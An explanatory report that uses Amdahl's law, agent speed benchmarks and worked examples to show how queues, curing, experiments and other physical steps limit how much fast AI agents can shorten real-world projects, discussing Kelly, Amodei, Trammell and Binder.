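# How physical process times limit fast AI agents in real-world projects

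## How physical steps limit a fast agent: terms and arithmetic

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that works toward a goal over many steps. It repeatedly reads the state of its task, chooses an action and carries it out through software. Agents write code, fill in forms, search the literature and draft designs, and they do much of this faster than people. Many projects also include physical steps, such as delivering a part, letting glue set, growing cells or pouring a foundation. The larger the share of a project's wall-clock time (the total time elapsed from start to end) that these steps take, the less a fast agent can shorten the project.

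### How an agent acts outside software

An agent has no body, but it can get many physical things done the way an engineer working from home does, with a browser, an e-mail account and a budget. It can order goods from a supplier, send a drawing to a contract manufacturer (a firm that makes parts to other people's designs), or send a protocol to a cloud laboratory (an automated laboratory that takes instructions and returns data through software). It can direct people, for instance by hiring a technician for a day and writing out what to do. It can also control any machine that has a software interface, from a 3D printer to a robot arm. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, includes much the same list in its description of a future "powerful AI".

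In each of these cases, the agent contributes a message that takes seconds or minutes to write. The supplier, machine or technician then works at the usual pace, and the agent cannot use the result until that work is done.

### How fast agents are now

The speed factor, s, is the number of times faster than a skilled person an agent does the thinking and computer work in a project. A current estimate comes from long desktop tasks, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts, e-mails and bank records. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 of these tasks and reports a median of about 1.6 hours of active work for a skilled person. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on 52 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its "high" reasoning setting, averaged 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Dividing the human median by this average gives an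 s of about six.

The factor of six is rough because it compares an average with a median, and the two cover different numbers of tasks. The average includes tasks that the agent failed. Astra earned 75% of the available points, so somebody would still have to find and fix its mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues also didn't time setting up the computer or checking the work. A simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives about 40 minutes per task on the same benchmark, at a score of 72.6%, which would reduce the factor to between two and three. The evaluation group METR publishes no exact runtimes because of this kind of variation. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete, and that the time depends heavily on who serves the model and how the agent is set up.

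One omission instead understates the agent's speed advantage, because the 1.6 hours count only active work and leave out the time people spend off work. A 40-hour week is less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so an agent that is six times faster per working hour and never stops is about 25 times faster by the calendar. For this report, the largest omission is the outside world. The researchers host their own copies of the bank, mail server and team chat in *OSWorld 2.0*, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions, so the figure includes no waiting for a delivery, a busy workshop or a slow reply.

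The factor also changes with the kind of work. On short desktop chores, Astra at low effort needs about 90 seconds, while the published human reference is 112 seconds. Some other models are slower than people at clicking through websites. In *ClawBench* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 593 seconds on everyday online tasks, and people took 266. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of small interface elements, the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as a person. The factor is much higher for programming. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, an agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for one such program, which Epoch and METR estimate would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is a factor of about 6 to 49.

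Some estimates are higher, but they cover only part of the work. OpenAI said in 2025 that models did a set of professional tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that this figure includes only the model's computing time. Amodei assumes 10 to 100 times human speed, based on how quickly models read and write a page.

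Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, let three leading agents work on 222 computer tasks without a time limit. The agents' median runtimes were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, while a parcel takes days to arrive.

### What a physical delay consists of

Suppose a metal bracket arrives twelve days after it was ordered. The order sat in the workshop's backlog for eight days. Clamping, cleaning, measuring and packing the bracket took most of a day, cutting it took three hours, and the courier took three days. The twelve days from order to delivery are the lead time, and they include three kinds of waiting.

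*Queue time* is the time an order or sample waits before its step begins because machines, stock or crews are busy. *Handling time* is the time people or robots spend moving, loading, joining and checking things between or during steps. *Process time* is the time the step itself takes, such as a cut, a courier's journey, a cure or an incubation. Each kind has its own remedy. For the bracket, a workshop with an idle machine would save eight days, while an infinitely fast cutter would save three hours. Money and spare capacity shorten queues, and better tools or robots can shorten handling. Process time can't fall below its physical floor, which is the shortest time a given method's chemistry, biology or physics allows. If an adhesive needs a day to cure at room temperature, intelligence alone can't shorten that day. The floor depends on the method, so it may change if someone finds another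 one, such as using a different adhesive or an oven.

The arithmetic below excludes waits for a permit, a committee or a colleague's answer, because no material, machine or organism determines how long they last.

Physical steps can also run side by side, so adding them all up overstates the delay. The total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. For example, suppose a test rig needs a custom housing, which takes two weeks to design and three to make, and a catalogue pump with a lead time of six weeks. Assembly takes one week once both parts arrive, so the rig is ready after seven weeks. If an agent designs the housing in an hour, the housing arrives about two weeks sooner, but the rig still takes seven weeks because assembly has to wait for the pump, which is on the critical path.

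### Amdahl's law for a project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them, and that the rest soon dominates the running time. The same reasoning applies to a project. Let f be the physical share of the original critical path, so that 1 − f is the share that goes on thinking and computer work. An agent leaves the first part as it was and divides the second by s. The new length, as a fraction of the old, is f + (1 − f)/s, and the speed-up is the inverse:

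speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/f. The formula gives the best case for a fixed plan, because shortening one chain of steps can leave another, such as the pump, as the longest.

A ten-week project with four weeks of thinking and six weeks of physical steps has an f of 0.6. An agent with a speed factor of 50 does the thinking in a little over half a day. The physical steps still take six weeks, so the project takes about 42.6 days instead of 70, a speed-up of 1.64. A faster agent alone could not raise the speed-up above 1/0.6, or 1.67. If the physical steps also become three times faster, the project takes about 14.6 days, a speed-up of 4.8.

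| Speed factor | Days, physical steps as before | Days, physical steps three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (people do the thinking) | 70 | 42 |
| 6 | 46.7 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 42.6 | 14.6 |
| Unlimited | 42 | 14 |

The table shows that a team of people with no agent finishes in 42 days if its physical steps run three times faster, exactly as soon as an infinitely fast agent with the old physical steps. It also shows that the uncertainty about how fast agents are matters little here. Raising the thinking speedup s from 6 to infinity saves less than five days of the original 70, because nearly all the remaining time is physical once thinking is several times faster. Whether s is 20 or 100 changes the total by about a day.

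The law also applies to short tasks on an ordinary desktop. In the tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues timed, Astra took 89.5 seconds on average. For 13.8 of those seconds, or 15%, the computer was carrying out clicks, returning screenshots or waiting at the agent's request, so even an instantaneous model would have finished only about 6.5 times faster. The researchers then used a faster connection, which cut the desktop's processing time, excluding requested waits, from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But the total rose to 99 seconds, because screenshots now came back before menus and dialogs had opened, and the agent looked again, waited and took more steps. The formula treats thinking and waiting as separate quantities, but in practice shortening a wait may create extra work for the agent.

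### Repeated rounds

Most development work does not run straight from thinking to making. It goes in rounds, each a cycle of designing, building or running, measuring and learning, whose result is needed before anyone can plan the next. If every round takes the same time, the total is

T = n × (thinking time/s + physical time)

where both times are per round and n is the serial depth, the number of rounds that must happen one after another. Trials that run side by side within a round do not add to n. A hundred samples in a hundred identical ovens take as long as one.

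If the ten-week project is split into five equal rounds, each has 5.6 days of thinking and 8.4 days of physical work. At a speed factor of 50, the project still takes 42.6 days. Doubling the factor to 100 saves less than seven hours, while reducing the number of rounds from five to two shortens the project to 17 days.

The time a project takes therefore depends heavily on n, which the team can partly choose. Suppose the team wants the lowest curing temperature that gives a strong enough bond, among 32 candidates, and is sure that the highest one works. With one oven, it can find the answer in five rounds, each halving the range that remains. With 31 ovens, it can test every other temperature at once and finish in one round. This takes a fifth of the time but about six times as many tests, and it is possible only because the team could list all 31 tests in advance. When the result of one round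 raises a question that nobody could have asked before, more ovens do not help. The remaining way to save time is to make some rounds unnecessary through better reasoning or simulation, and how often that is possible is the first point in dispute.

Mistakes increase n, the number of rounds. An error in a desktop task adds a quarter of an hour, but an error in a drawing that has already gone to the workshop adds a whole round. If one round in four fails because of a design error and has to be repeated, the expected number of rounds rises by a third, and the project takes about 57 days at a speed factor of 50. An agent that never makes such errors needs only 47 days, even at a speed factor of 6. Present agents are better at working fast than at avoiding mistakes of this kind. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research workflows, models took between a fifth and two-thirds of the time that PhD-level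 experts needed but were far less successful. An agent with time to spare should therefore use it to check its work before sending anything out.

People also disagree about the physical time per round. The 8.4 days in the example could be mostly queues and handling, which money and machines might largely remove. Or they could be mostly spent waiting for a cell culture that is already growing as fast as it can. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so you have to examine the actual steps to know which one applies.

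The last disagreement is over whether a given project needs new physical work at all. Some goals require a new factory or instrument. Others may be achievable with existing equipment, data that has already been collected, or people already on site. In those cases f shrinks, and the speed factor, which hardly mattered in the table, matters a great deal. Without its physical steps, the ten-week project would be four weeks of thinking, which would take about thirteen and a half hours at a speed factor of 50.

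## The view that physical steps set a floor under project time

Some projects depend on facts that nobody yet knows, such as whether a drug works or how long a bearing lasts. On this view, such a project can't finish before the experiments that supply those facts. Supporters therefore expect that it will always need at least one round of experiments, and that the physical steps in each round will always take some time. They disagree about how high the floor is, and some still expect very rapid progress.

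### Thought without experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, stated the view in *Thinkism*, an essay posted on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. Kelly criticized the idea of a technological singularity, in which machines smarter than people would design still smarter ones and would soon solve every technical problem. He quoted a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a group that promoted the idea. In it, a new AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, then e-mails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier brings proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices.

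Kelly accepted that people could build such an AI, quite possibly before 2045. But he expected "not much" to happen the next day, because he thought people who believed in the scenario were confusing intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to describe the belief that people can solve a problem just by thinking about it smartly enough. To find out how cells age, researchers have to run experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run fast, but researchers have to check it against real cells, which don't speed up. Kelly did hope that AI would speed up discovery significantly, but he denied that the results would be instant.

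The AI system AlphaFold has since provided a rough test of the protein part of the scenario. Finding a single protein's structure used to take a doctoral thesis, and AlphaFold now predicts one in seconds. But Duraisamy estimates in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that producing the data AlphaFold learned from probably took 100,000 PhD-years. The experiments had to come first, as Kelly's argument implies. But they only had to be done once, and biologists can now often skip them when they want the structure of another protein.

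*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, separates two questions: how much data a conclusion requires, and whether experiments can go faster than they do now. On the first, it points out that people can have the means to make a discovery long before they make it. They had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. The Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. A greater intelligence might therefore learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

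On the second question, the reply suggests running each experiment faster, getting more out of each one, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones first. For example, it cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds per cycle, using 23 nanolitres of each. This produces more results per cycle but doesn't let the next cycle start any sooner. Making experiments smaller does shorten some of them. The reply suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of a weight from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of 55 metres takes about 3.3 seconds and a fall of one millimetre about 0.014 seconds, which is more than 200 times quicker. But cells are already small, and they don't divide faster in a droplet than in a flask.

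The fourth remedy, choosing better experiments, is the reply's best point because it reduces the number of rounds. The ratio of ten to a thousand is only a guess, though, and the historical evidence suggests a smaller gain. The reply subjectively estimates that innovation ran three to four times faster during the Second World War than before it. *Think Twice* also concedes that physical experiments will still have to verify simulated models, yet it suggests that a superintelligence's timeline might be measured in microseconds. These two claims are hard to reconcile for a project whose verification takes a week.

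A later essay, *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, extends Kelly's argument to how an AI becomes intelligent. It argues that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of problems, which comes only from laborious contact with the real world. If so, learning to pick the right ten experiments also takes time.

### Amodei's irreducible minimum

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei combines this view with a forecast of very fast progress. He starts from the economic idea of marginal returns. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He likewise asks how much a project gains from more intelligence, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

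His answer has five parts. First, experiments on cells, animals and hardware can go only as fast as the physical processes involved. Second, data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, laws, habits and the duty not to harm people limit what an AI may do, although these human constraints are not physical process times. Fifth, the laws of physics rule some things out, such as faster-than-light travel.

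The speed of the outside world matters most because many experiments have to be done in sequence. Eight rounds of three-month mouse experiments, for instance, take two years however fast the agent is. Amodei argues that a major project, such as curing cancer, may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

Amodei adds that a limit that is fixed in the short run may become less strict later. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. The two-year minimum would then no longer apply, but developing the new method would take its own rounds of experiments. He therefore expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and expects intelligence to get around more of them over time, though never all of them.

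With these limits in place, he still predicts that powerful AI will deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. The forecast rests on a claim about where progress comes from. Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a broad tool or technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He gives several reasons why more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more:

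- The same few people often make them, which suggests skill and not a long random search.
- Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.
- Successful projects are often small and poorly supported, so money can't be the main ingredient.
- Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.

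The last reason best explains how the forecast can be compatible with the floor. Amodei expects many more projects to run side by side, while each one may remain fairly slow. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He thinks a highly effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. Five to ten years would then allow five to ten rounds of attempts, each covering as many drugs as laboratories can handle, while a single year would allow only one round. A century of progress in one year would require far too many things to work the first time.

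The tenfold figure is a guess, and the CRISPR example supports it less well than it seems to. Researchers first saw the repeated DNA sequences in 1987. A team did not show that these sequences are part of an immune system until 2007, when it exposed bacteria to viruses. Researchers did take some of the 25 years to make connections they could have made sooner, but they also needed time for experiments, without which they had little to connect. The path also looks shorter in hindsight because we now know which of many curiosities was worth pursuing.

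AI may speed up other fields less. Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, applies Amdahl's law field by field and guesses that AI can address 90% of what slows down pure mathematics but only 30% in commercial aviation. Even a perfect AI would then speed up aviation by only about 1.4 times. The remaining 70% includes prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests, but also regulators, pilot training and the replacement of whole fleets, so physical steps alone would allow a larger speedup. On drugs, he and Amodei disagree less than the two headline numbers suggest, since he also expects AI to design candidates in hours and tests in animals and people to take years. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence" into an economic model in which the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs,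 how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Amodei's forecast needs a great deal of research to run in parallel. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines how much research can run in parallel. Trammell wrote it for Epoch AI, the research group where he is head of economics.

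His argument begins with a difference between making things and discovering things. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, because it can do everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the result is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks for people or agents to do at the same time, and then combine the results.

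The standard models of growth leave this out. They assume that with enough researchers, technology can advance as fast as you like at any given moment, even though diminishing returns mean that doubling the researchers may not double the rate of progress. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and gives the example of a factory where engineers are trying to speed up robot production or lower its cost. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify a possible improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably have to do this several times before the factory runs any better.

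What would help is a tool that lets more of the work happen at once, for example a simulator of the production line accurate enough for engineers to test many changes in parallel. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*. The category also includes methods of organising people or agents, such as the "agent teams" that Anthropic has developed to coordinate many AI agents. In his model, the effective amount of research is whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology to use them in parallel:

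effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 agents but can divide its problem into only 200 useful tasks. It can do only 200 tasks' worth of research, and another 10,000 agents would add nothing. A simulator that allows 400 useful tasks would double the amount of research.

Trammell thinks researchers were usually the scarcer of the two in the past, which is why economists could ignore the other term. But if AI automates research, the number of researchers could explode. He distinguishes three cases, based on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, progress accelerates as the older models predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential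 growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

Trammell's ten-minute ceiling applies to today's engineers with today's tools, and he doesn't claim a permanent limit. Better tools and robots might make it possible to redesign and rebuild the factory much more quickly. He claims only that the ceiling affects whether and when an explosion in AI research occurs, not that it will delay one. He also mentions other ways AI could speed up research, such as better judgement about what to try.

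Trammell writes mainly about AI research, where an experiment is mostly a long computation, and uses the robot factory as a thought experiment. He sees two obstacles to running AI research in parallel. The first is that agents have to coordinate to avoid duplicating each other's work, which is much the same problem in a chemistry laboratory as in a data centre. The second is serial depth, meaning that some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Faster chips can shorten each experiment in AI research, but they can't make an adhesive cure sooner. His argument is therefore stronger for physical projects than for AI research, unless teams can manage with fewer rounds of experiments.

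### Ways to do with fewer rounds

The most direct way is to try several approaches at once. RAND had found that running rival projects side by side can be the most efficient policy in the early, cheap stages of a development programme, most clearly when the US Air Force wanted a large technical advance. Nelson (1959) developed a mathematical model of this policy at RAND in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analysed how different schedules trade cost against time when there are many possible approaches, each unlikely to succeed.

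Suppose each approach independently has a 10% chance of working, and a trial takes one round. With m trials side by side, the probability that at least one succeeds in a given round is 1 − 0.9^m, so the expected number of rounds until the first success is 1/(1 − 0.9^m).

| Trials side by side | Expected rounds to one success | Expected trials to one success | Expected rounds to five successes in sequence |
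|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 31 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 5 |

Running ten trials at a time instead of one removes about 85% of the rounds but uses 50% more trials. Going from ten to thirty doubles the number of trials and saves only half a round. The last column describes a project with five problems that must be solved in order. Parallel trials can bring it close to five rounds but never below.

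Accelerated life testing leaves the number of rounds alone and shortens each one. An engineer who wants to know whether a circuit will last ten years can run it hot, because many of the chemical processes that wear it out go faster at high temperatures. The usual estimate of how much faster is

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where E is the energy barrier of the failure process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a circuit ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so 47 days of testing stand in for ten years of use. But if the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22, and the same 47 days cover less than three years. Engineers therefore still need other tests, or failures in actual use, to learn which number is right. The method can also mislead if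 the heat causes a kind of failure that would never occur in normal use. It is no help at all with a culture of human cells, which die at temperatures only a little above their own.

A simulator can do more, since it moves whole rounds from the workshop into software, where the agent's speed counts. Chip designers, for example, test a chip extensively in software before sending it to be made, because each manufactured version, called a *spin*, takes months. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 engineers and other participants, 320 of them on custom chip projects, and found that verification, the work of checking a design, takes about half of project time. Even so, Siemens EDA reports that only 5% of the chip respondents had a design that worked on the first spin, compared with 14.4% in 2024.

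Earlier figures were higher. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, who leads the survey for the company, gives a historical level of around 30% and a previous low of 24%. The survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the fall from 14.4% to 5% is the safest comparison. Makers of processors and AI chips, which are among the most complex designs, are also strongly represented. The survey counts only the rounds left after simulation and has no comparison group of teams that work without simulators, so it can't show how many rounds simulation saves, though the number is surely large.

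The failures that remain tend to come from how the parts work together. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the finished product can fail under real operating conditions even if every block of the chip is correct and the software starts up in emulation. The cause may be an interaction between, say, power, firmware and workload that different teams checked separately or that nobody wrote down. Simulation can miss such interactions because a simulator contains only what its makers knew to include.

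This gets worse as designs grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 50 such interactions and that simulation leaves each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The whole chip then works the first time in 36% of cases. With 150 interactions and equally good simulation, the figure falls to 5%. If a better agent raised the chance for each interaction to 99.9%, the larger chip would work the first time in 86% of cases, but somebody would still have to make the chip and test it to find out whether it worked.

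An agent can also make the prediction easier by choosing a design that is easy to test. It can use parts whose behaviour is well known, keep the connections between them simple, and arrange the design so that changing one part means retesting only that part. For the chip above, cutting the interactions from 150 back to 50 would reverse the loss caused by tripling them. This approach usually sacrifices some performance, and it works only when the goal leaves a choice of design. It can help a team that wants a reliable pump, for example, but not one that wants to know why neurons die, because that team has to study neurons as they are.

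Kelly is therefore right that researchers have to check every model at the pace of the real thing, but this objection to simulation is easy to overstate. They may need to do most of the checking only once, as with AlphaFold, and later projects can use the result. A project in a field with good models may need one or two physical rounds to catch what the model missed. Where the models are poor, the agent has to spend its first rounds collecting data to improve them, and thinking faster doesn't shorten those rounds.

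### How to measure serial depth

How many rounds a task needs is an empirical question, and Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how far research can run in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether that size changes.

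A more useful experiment for physical projects would fix the number of trials and vary the number of rounds. Agents could search for the strongest adhesive with 96 trials each, using the same laboratory and materials. Some would specify all 96 trials in advance, and others would get two rounds of 48, four of 24 or eight of 12. If the results stopped improving after two rounds, the task would have a serial depth of about two for that agent. The researchers could repeat the experiment with a stronger agent, or with a simulator. If the stronger agent did as well in two rounds as the weaker one in eight, intelligence would be replacing rounds, as *Think Twice* predicts. If both needed all eight, Kelly would be right about that task. With an adhesive that cures in a day, the longest version would take little more than a week.

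## The view that most of the waiting can be removed

A second group of writers focuses on the physical time in each round and thinks most of it is avoidable. They accept that paint has to dry and cells have to grow. But they argue that in an ordinary project, materials also spend much of their time in a queue or on a shelf over the weekend, or go through a slow method chosen because it was cheap. If so, the time a job takes today is a poor guide to the minimum time its physical processes need.

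### Why ordinary projects take so long

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, works out the numbers behind this view. He assumes AI that can do all human mental work and control robots, but no other new technology.

Elsewhere he separates the time it takes to make something from the time a customer waits for it. Buyers wait years for a large power transformer, but he estimates that manufacturing takes about three months. Shipyards have backlogs of several years but need about twelve months to build a hull. The rest of the wait is time in a queue rather than physical work. New buildings start late for other reasons. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein found in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (2024) that commercial projects in the United States spend about a year and a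 half in planning, and that developers abandon roughly a third of them during that time. Anyone who measures building speed from the date on the first drawing counts permits and financing as if they were physical steps.

Companies accept delays because waiting costs them little. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Binder calculates that if capital costs 5% a year, a factory that takes two years to build costs only about 10% more than one built instantly. Few owners would pay for night shifts and spare machines to save that much. But if capital could double in ten months, as it could in his model of an automated economy, a two-year delay would mean missing more than one doubling, and owners would pay a great deal to avoid it.

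### The levers, and what each one acts on

Suppose an agent needs a painted steel frame bolted to a concrete pad. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is common.

| Step | Usual days | Change | Days after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel comes from the supplier | 10 | Workshop keeps the steel in stock | 0 |
| Order waits in the workshop's backlog | 15 | Agent pays for priority | 0 |
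| Workshop cuts and welds for 40 hours | 7 | Crews work round the clock | 2 |
| Frame waits for the paint shop | 5 | Painter is ready when the frame is | 0 |
| Paint cures | 2 | None | 2 |
| Truck delivers the frame | 3 | None | 3 |
| Concrete pad hardens | 7 | Crew pours it on the first day, alongside the other steps | 0 added |
| Total | 49 | | 7 |

The project takes a seventh of the time, although the welders, the paint and the truck are no faster than before.

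*Working round the clock* shortens steps that stop when people go home. Forty hours of welding take a week of single shifts but less than two days of continuous work. Paint would dry no sooner, because it already dries overnight. Binder expects a robot economy to run its factories somewhere between wartime staffing, which is continuous apart from realistic stops, and a theoretical 168 hours a week. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but tools would still wear out and equipment would still have to cool. Industry as a whole has less to gain than a single-shift workshop, which could increase its hours fourfold. In Binder's model, going from today's operation to wartime staffing raises the maximum growth rate by only about 40%, presumably because many heavy plants already run day and night.

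*Removing the gaps between steps* cuts queue and handling time. In Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build quickly, the materials would need only about two days of physical processing (an average weighted by the energy that goes into them) if all the factories stood next to each other. A few days of loading, storage and transport at each link in the supply chain would add up to more than that. The two-day figure is a calculation for a system that nobody has built, and it assumes as much robot labour as the system needs.

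*Overlapping* lets the next step begin before the last one has finished. If 100 parts each need three minutes on each of three machines, a workshop that moves them as a batch takes fifteen hours, five for each machine. Passing each part on as soon as it is ready cuts the job to five hours and six minutes. Overlap is riskier when the earlier step produces information. A crew that pours the pad before the frame's drawing is final may set the bolts in the wrong place, and an agent that makes mistakes in its drawings will lose some of the days it saved.

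Holding stock and prefabrication both move work off the critical path. Stocked parts are made before the project begins, which works for standard steel but not for a part the agent has just designed. With prefabrication, a factory makes wall panels or pipe assemblies while a crew prepares the ground. The panels may take just as long to make, but they no longer hold up work on the site.

*Paying for priority* moves one order to the front of the queue and everybody else's back. It works well for a single project and not at all for an economy in which every agent pays. Then only spare capacity helps. For a single machine with orders that arrive at random and vary widely in length, the usual approximation is

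average wait = average job time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 90% busy, an order waits for nine times the length of an average job. At 50%, it waits for one. Short queues therefore require machines that often stand idle, which conflicts with running every machine as hard as possible. An owner who adds a night shift shortens the queue only if some of the new hours stay free. Better scheduling can ease the conflict by making orders arrive less randomly, and agents should be good at that.

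*Replacing a slow method* is the only option that reduces the process time itself. An oven could cure the frame's paint in an hour, and a van could take it to the site within a day, so the frame would arrive in under three days. The project would still take seven days, because the pad would then be on the critical path. To gain anything from the oven and the van, the agent would also have to replace the pad, for example with a ready-made slab from stock.

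A faster method is usually worse in some other way. Today's converters for solar power would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow slowly. Binder's design uses ordinary silicon instead, which makes the converter's iron core about 2.7 times heavier. Similarly, milling a housing from a solid block wastes metal but avoids the wait for a mould.

### How far each kind of step could shrink

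In an appendix to the third part of his series, Binder estimates how much an automated economy could shorten each kind of step. He removes regulatory time because he is interested in what is physically possible.

| Kind of step | Binder's figure for today | Assumed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Most manufacturing | 1 to 3 weeks | About 3 times faster |
| Advanced computer chips | 90 days | About 3 times faster |
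| Iron and steel | 3 days | About 3 times faster |
| Commissioning of heavy plant | Varies by industry | About 3 times faster |
| Shipping | Varies by mode | 1.3 to 3 times faster |
| Farming | 60 days | 20% |
| Forestry | 90 days | 20% |
| Curing of precast concrete | 2 weeks | None |
| Cell culture for biological drugs | 30 to 60 days | None |

Commissioning means testing and adjusting newly installed equipment until it works as intended. The forestry figure covers felling and milling standing trees, not the decades they took to grow. Binder guesses that robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months, while most now take one to two years.

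Binder lists five things that no amount of labour can hurry past a certain point:

- *Refractory cures.* The heat-resistant lining of a new furnace has to warm up slowly or it cracks. He allows one to two weeks for this in high-temperature plants.
- *Fab yield curves.* A new chip factory, or fab, makes many faulty chips at first, and its engineers learn from one production run how to improve the next.
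- *Catalyst conditioning.* Some chemical plants have to prepare their catalysts under controlled conditions before normal production can start.
- *Concrete hydration.* Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water.
- *Biological growth cycles.* Crops and cell cultures need time to grow.

Silicon for chips is another example. A machine slowly pulls a single crystal out of molten silicon. If it pulls too fast, the crystal fractures or develops internal stresses, according to *RAMageddon* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The finished ingot then has to cool over several days so that it doesn't warp. Similarly, copper refiners could deposit the metal faster with a higher current, but it would grow in branching spikes, so Binder allows about a week.

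Some of these minimum times are less fixed than others. Improving yield takes a series of rounds, and engineers who understood the process better might need fewer of them. Concrete producers can already speed up hardening with heat or faster-setting cement, so Binder is being cautious when he leaves that figure unchanged. He is much less cautious about manufacturing, where he applies the same factor of three to nearly every process, from car parts to computer chips. Production of a wafer that spends most of its 90 days waiting between machines can be sped up far more than production of one that spends most of them inside a furnace.

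Binder bases today's values on how long factories and builders take to make things, excluding the backlog. The compressed values are meant to match the fastest benchmarks that anyone can demonstrate now, assuming robot crews that never stop and as much prefabrication as possible. But he doesn't test the factors directly, for example by speeding up a real production line until something breaks. He also says that Anthropic's Claude models helped with every part of the project, and that he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and polished them less than the main text. The threefold figures are therefore best read as informed guesses. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

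The figures also describe a whole economy, and a single project differs from an economy in two ways. First, an economy can make up for slow production by running more of it at once. When a reader suggested that chip manufacturing would hold back growth, Binder replied that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". But a project that needs one particular chip doesn't get it sooner because more chips are being made. Second, a project has to wait for its own slow steps, whatever the average speedup across the economy. In the ten-week example from the first section, making all the physical steps three times faster cut the total to 14.6 days at a speed factor of 50. If two of the six physical weeks are a cell culture that can't be shortened, the total is 23.9 days, 14 of which are spent on the culture.

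### Smaller machines run faster

Building smaller machines can also save time. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that parts moving at a given speed finish each operation sooner in a smaller machine because they have less far to go. Assembly time may therefore shrink roughly in proportion to the machine's size.

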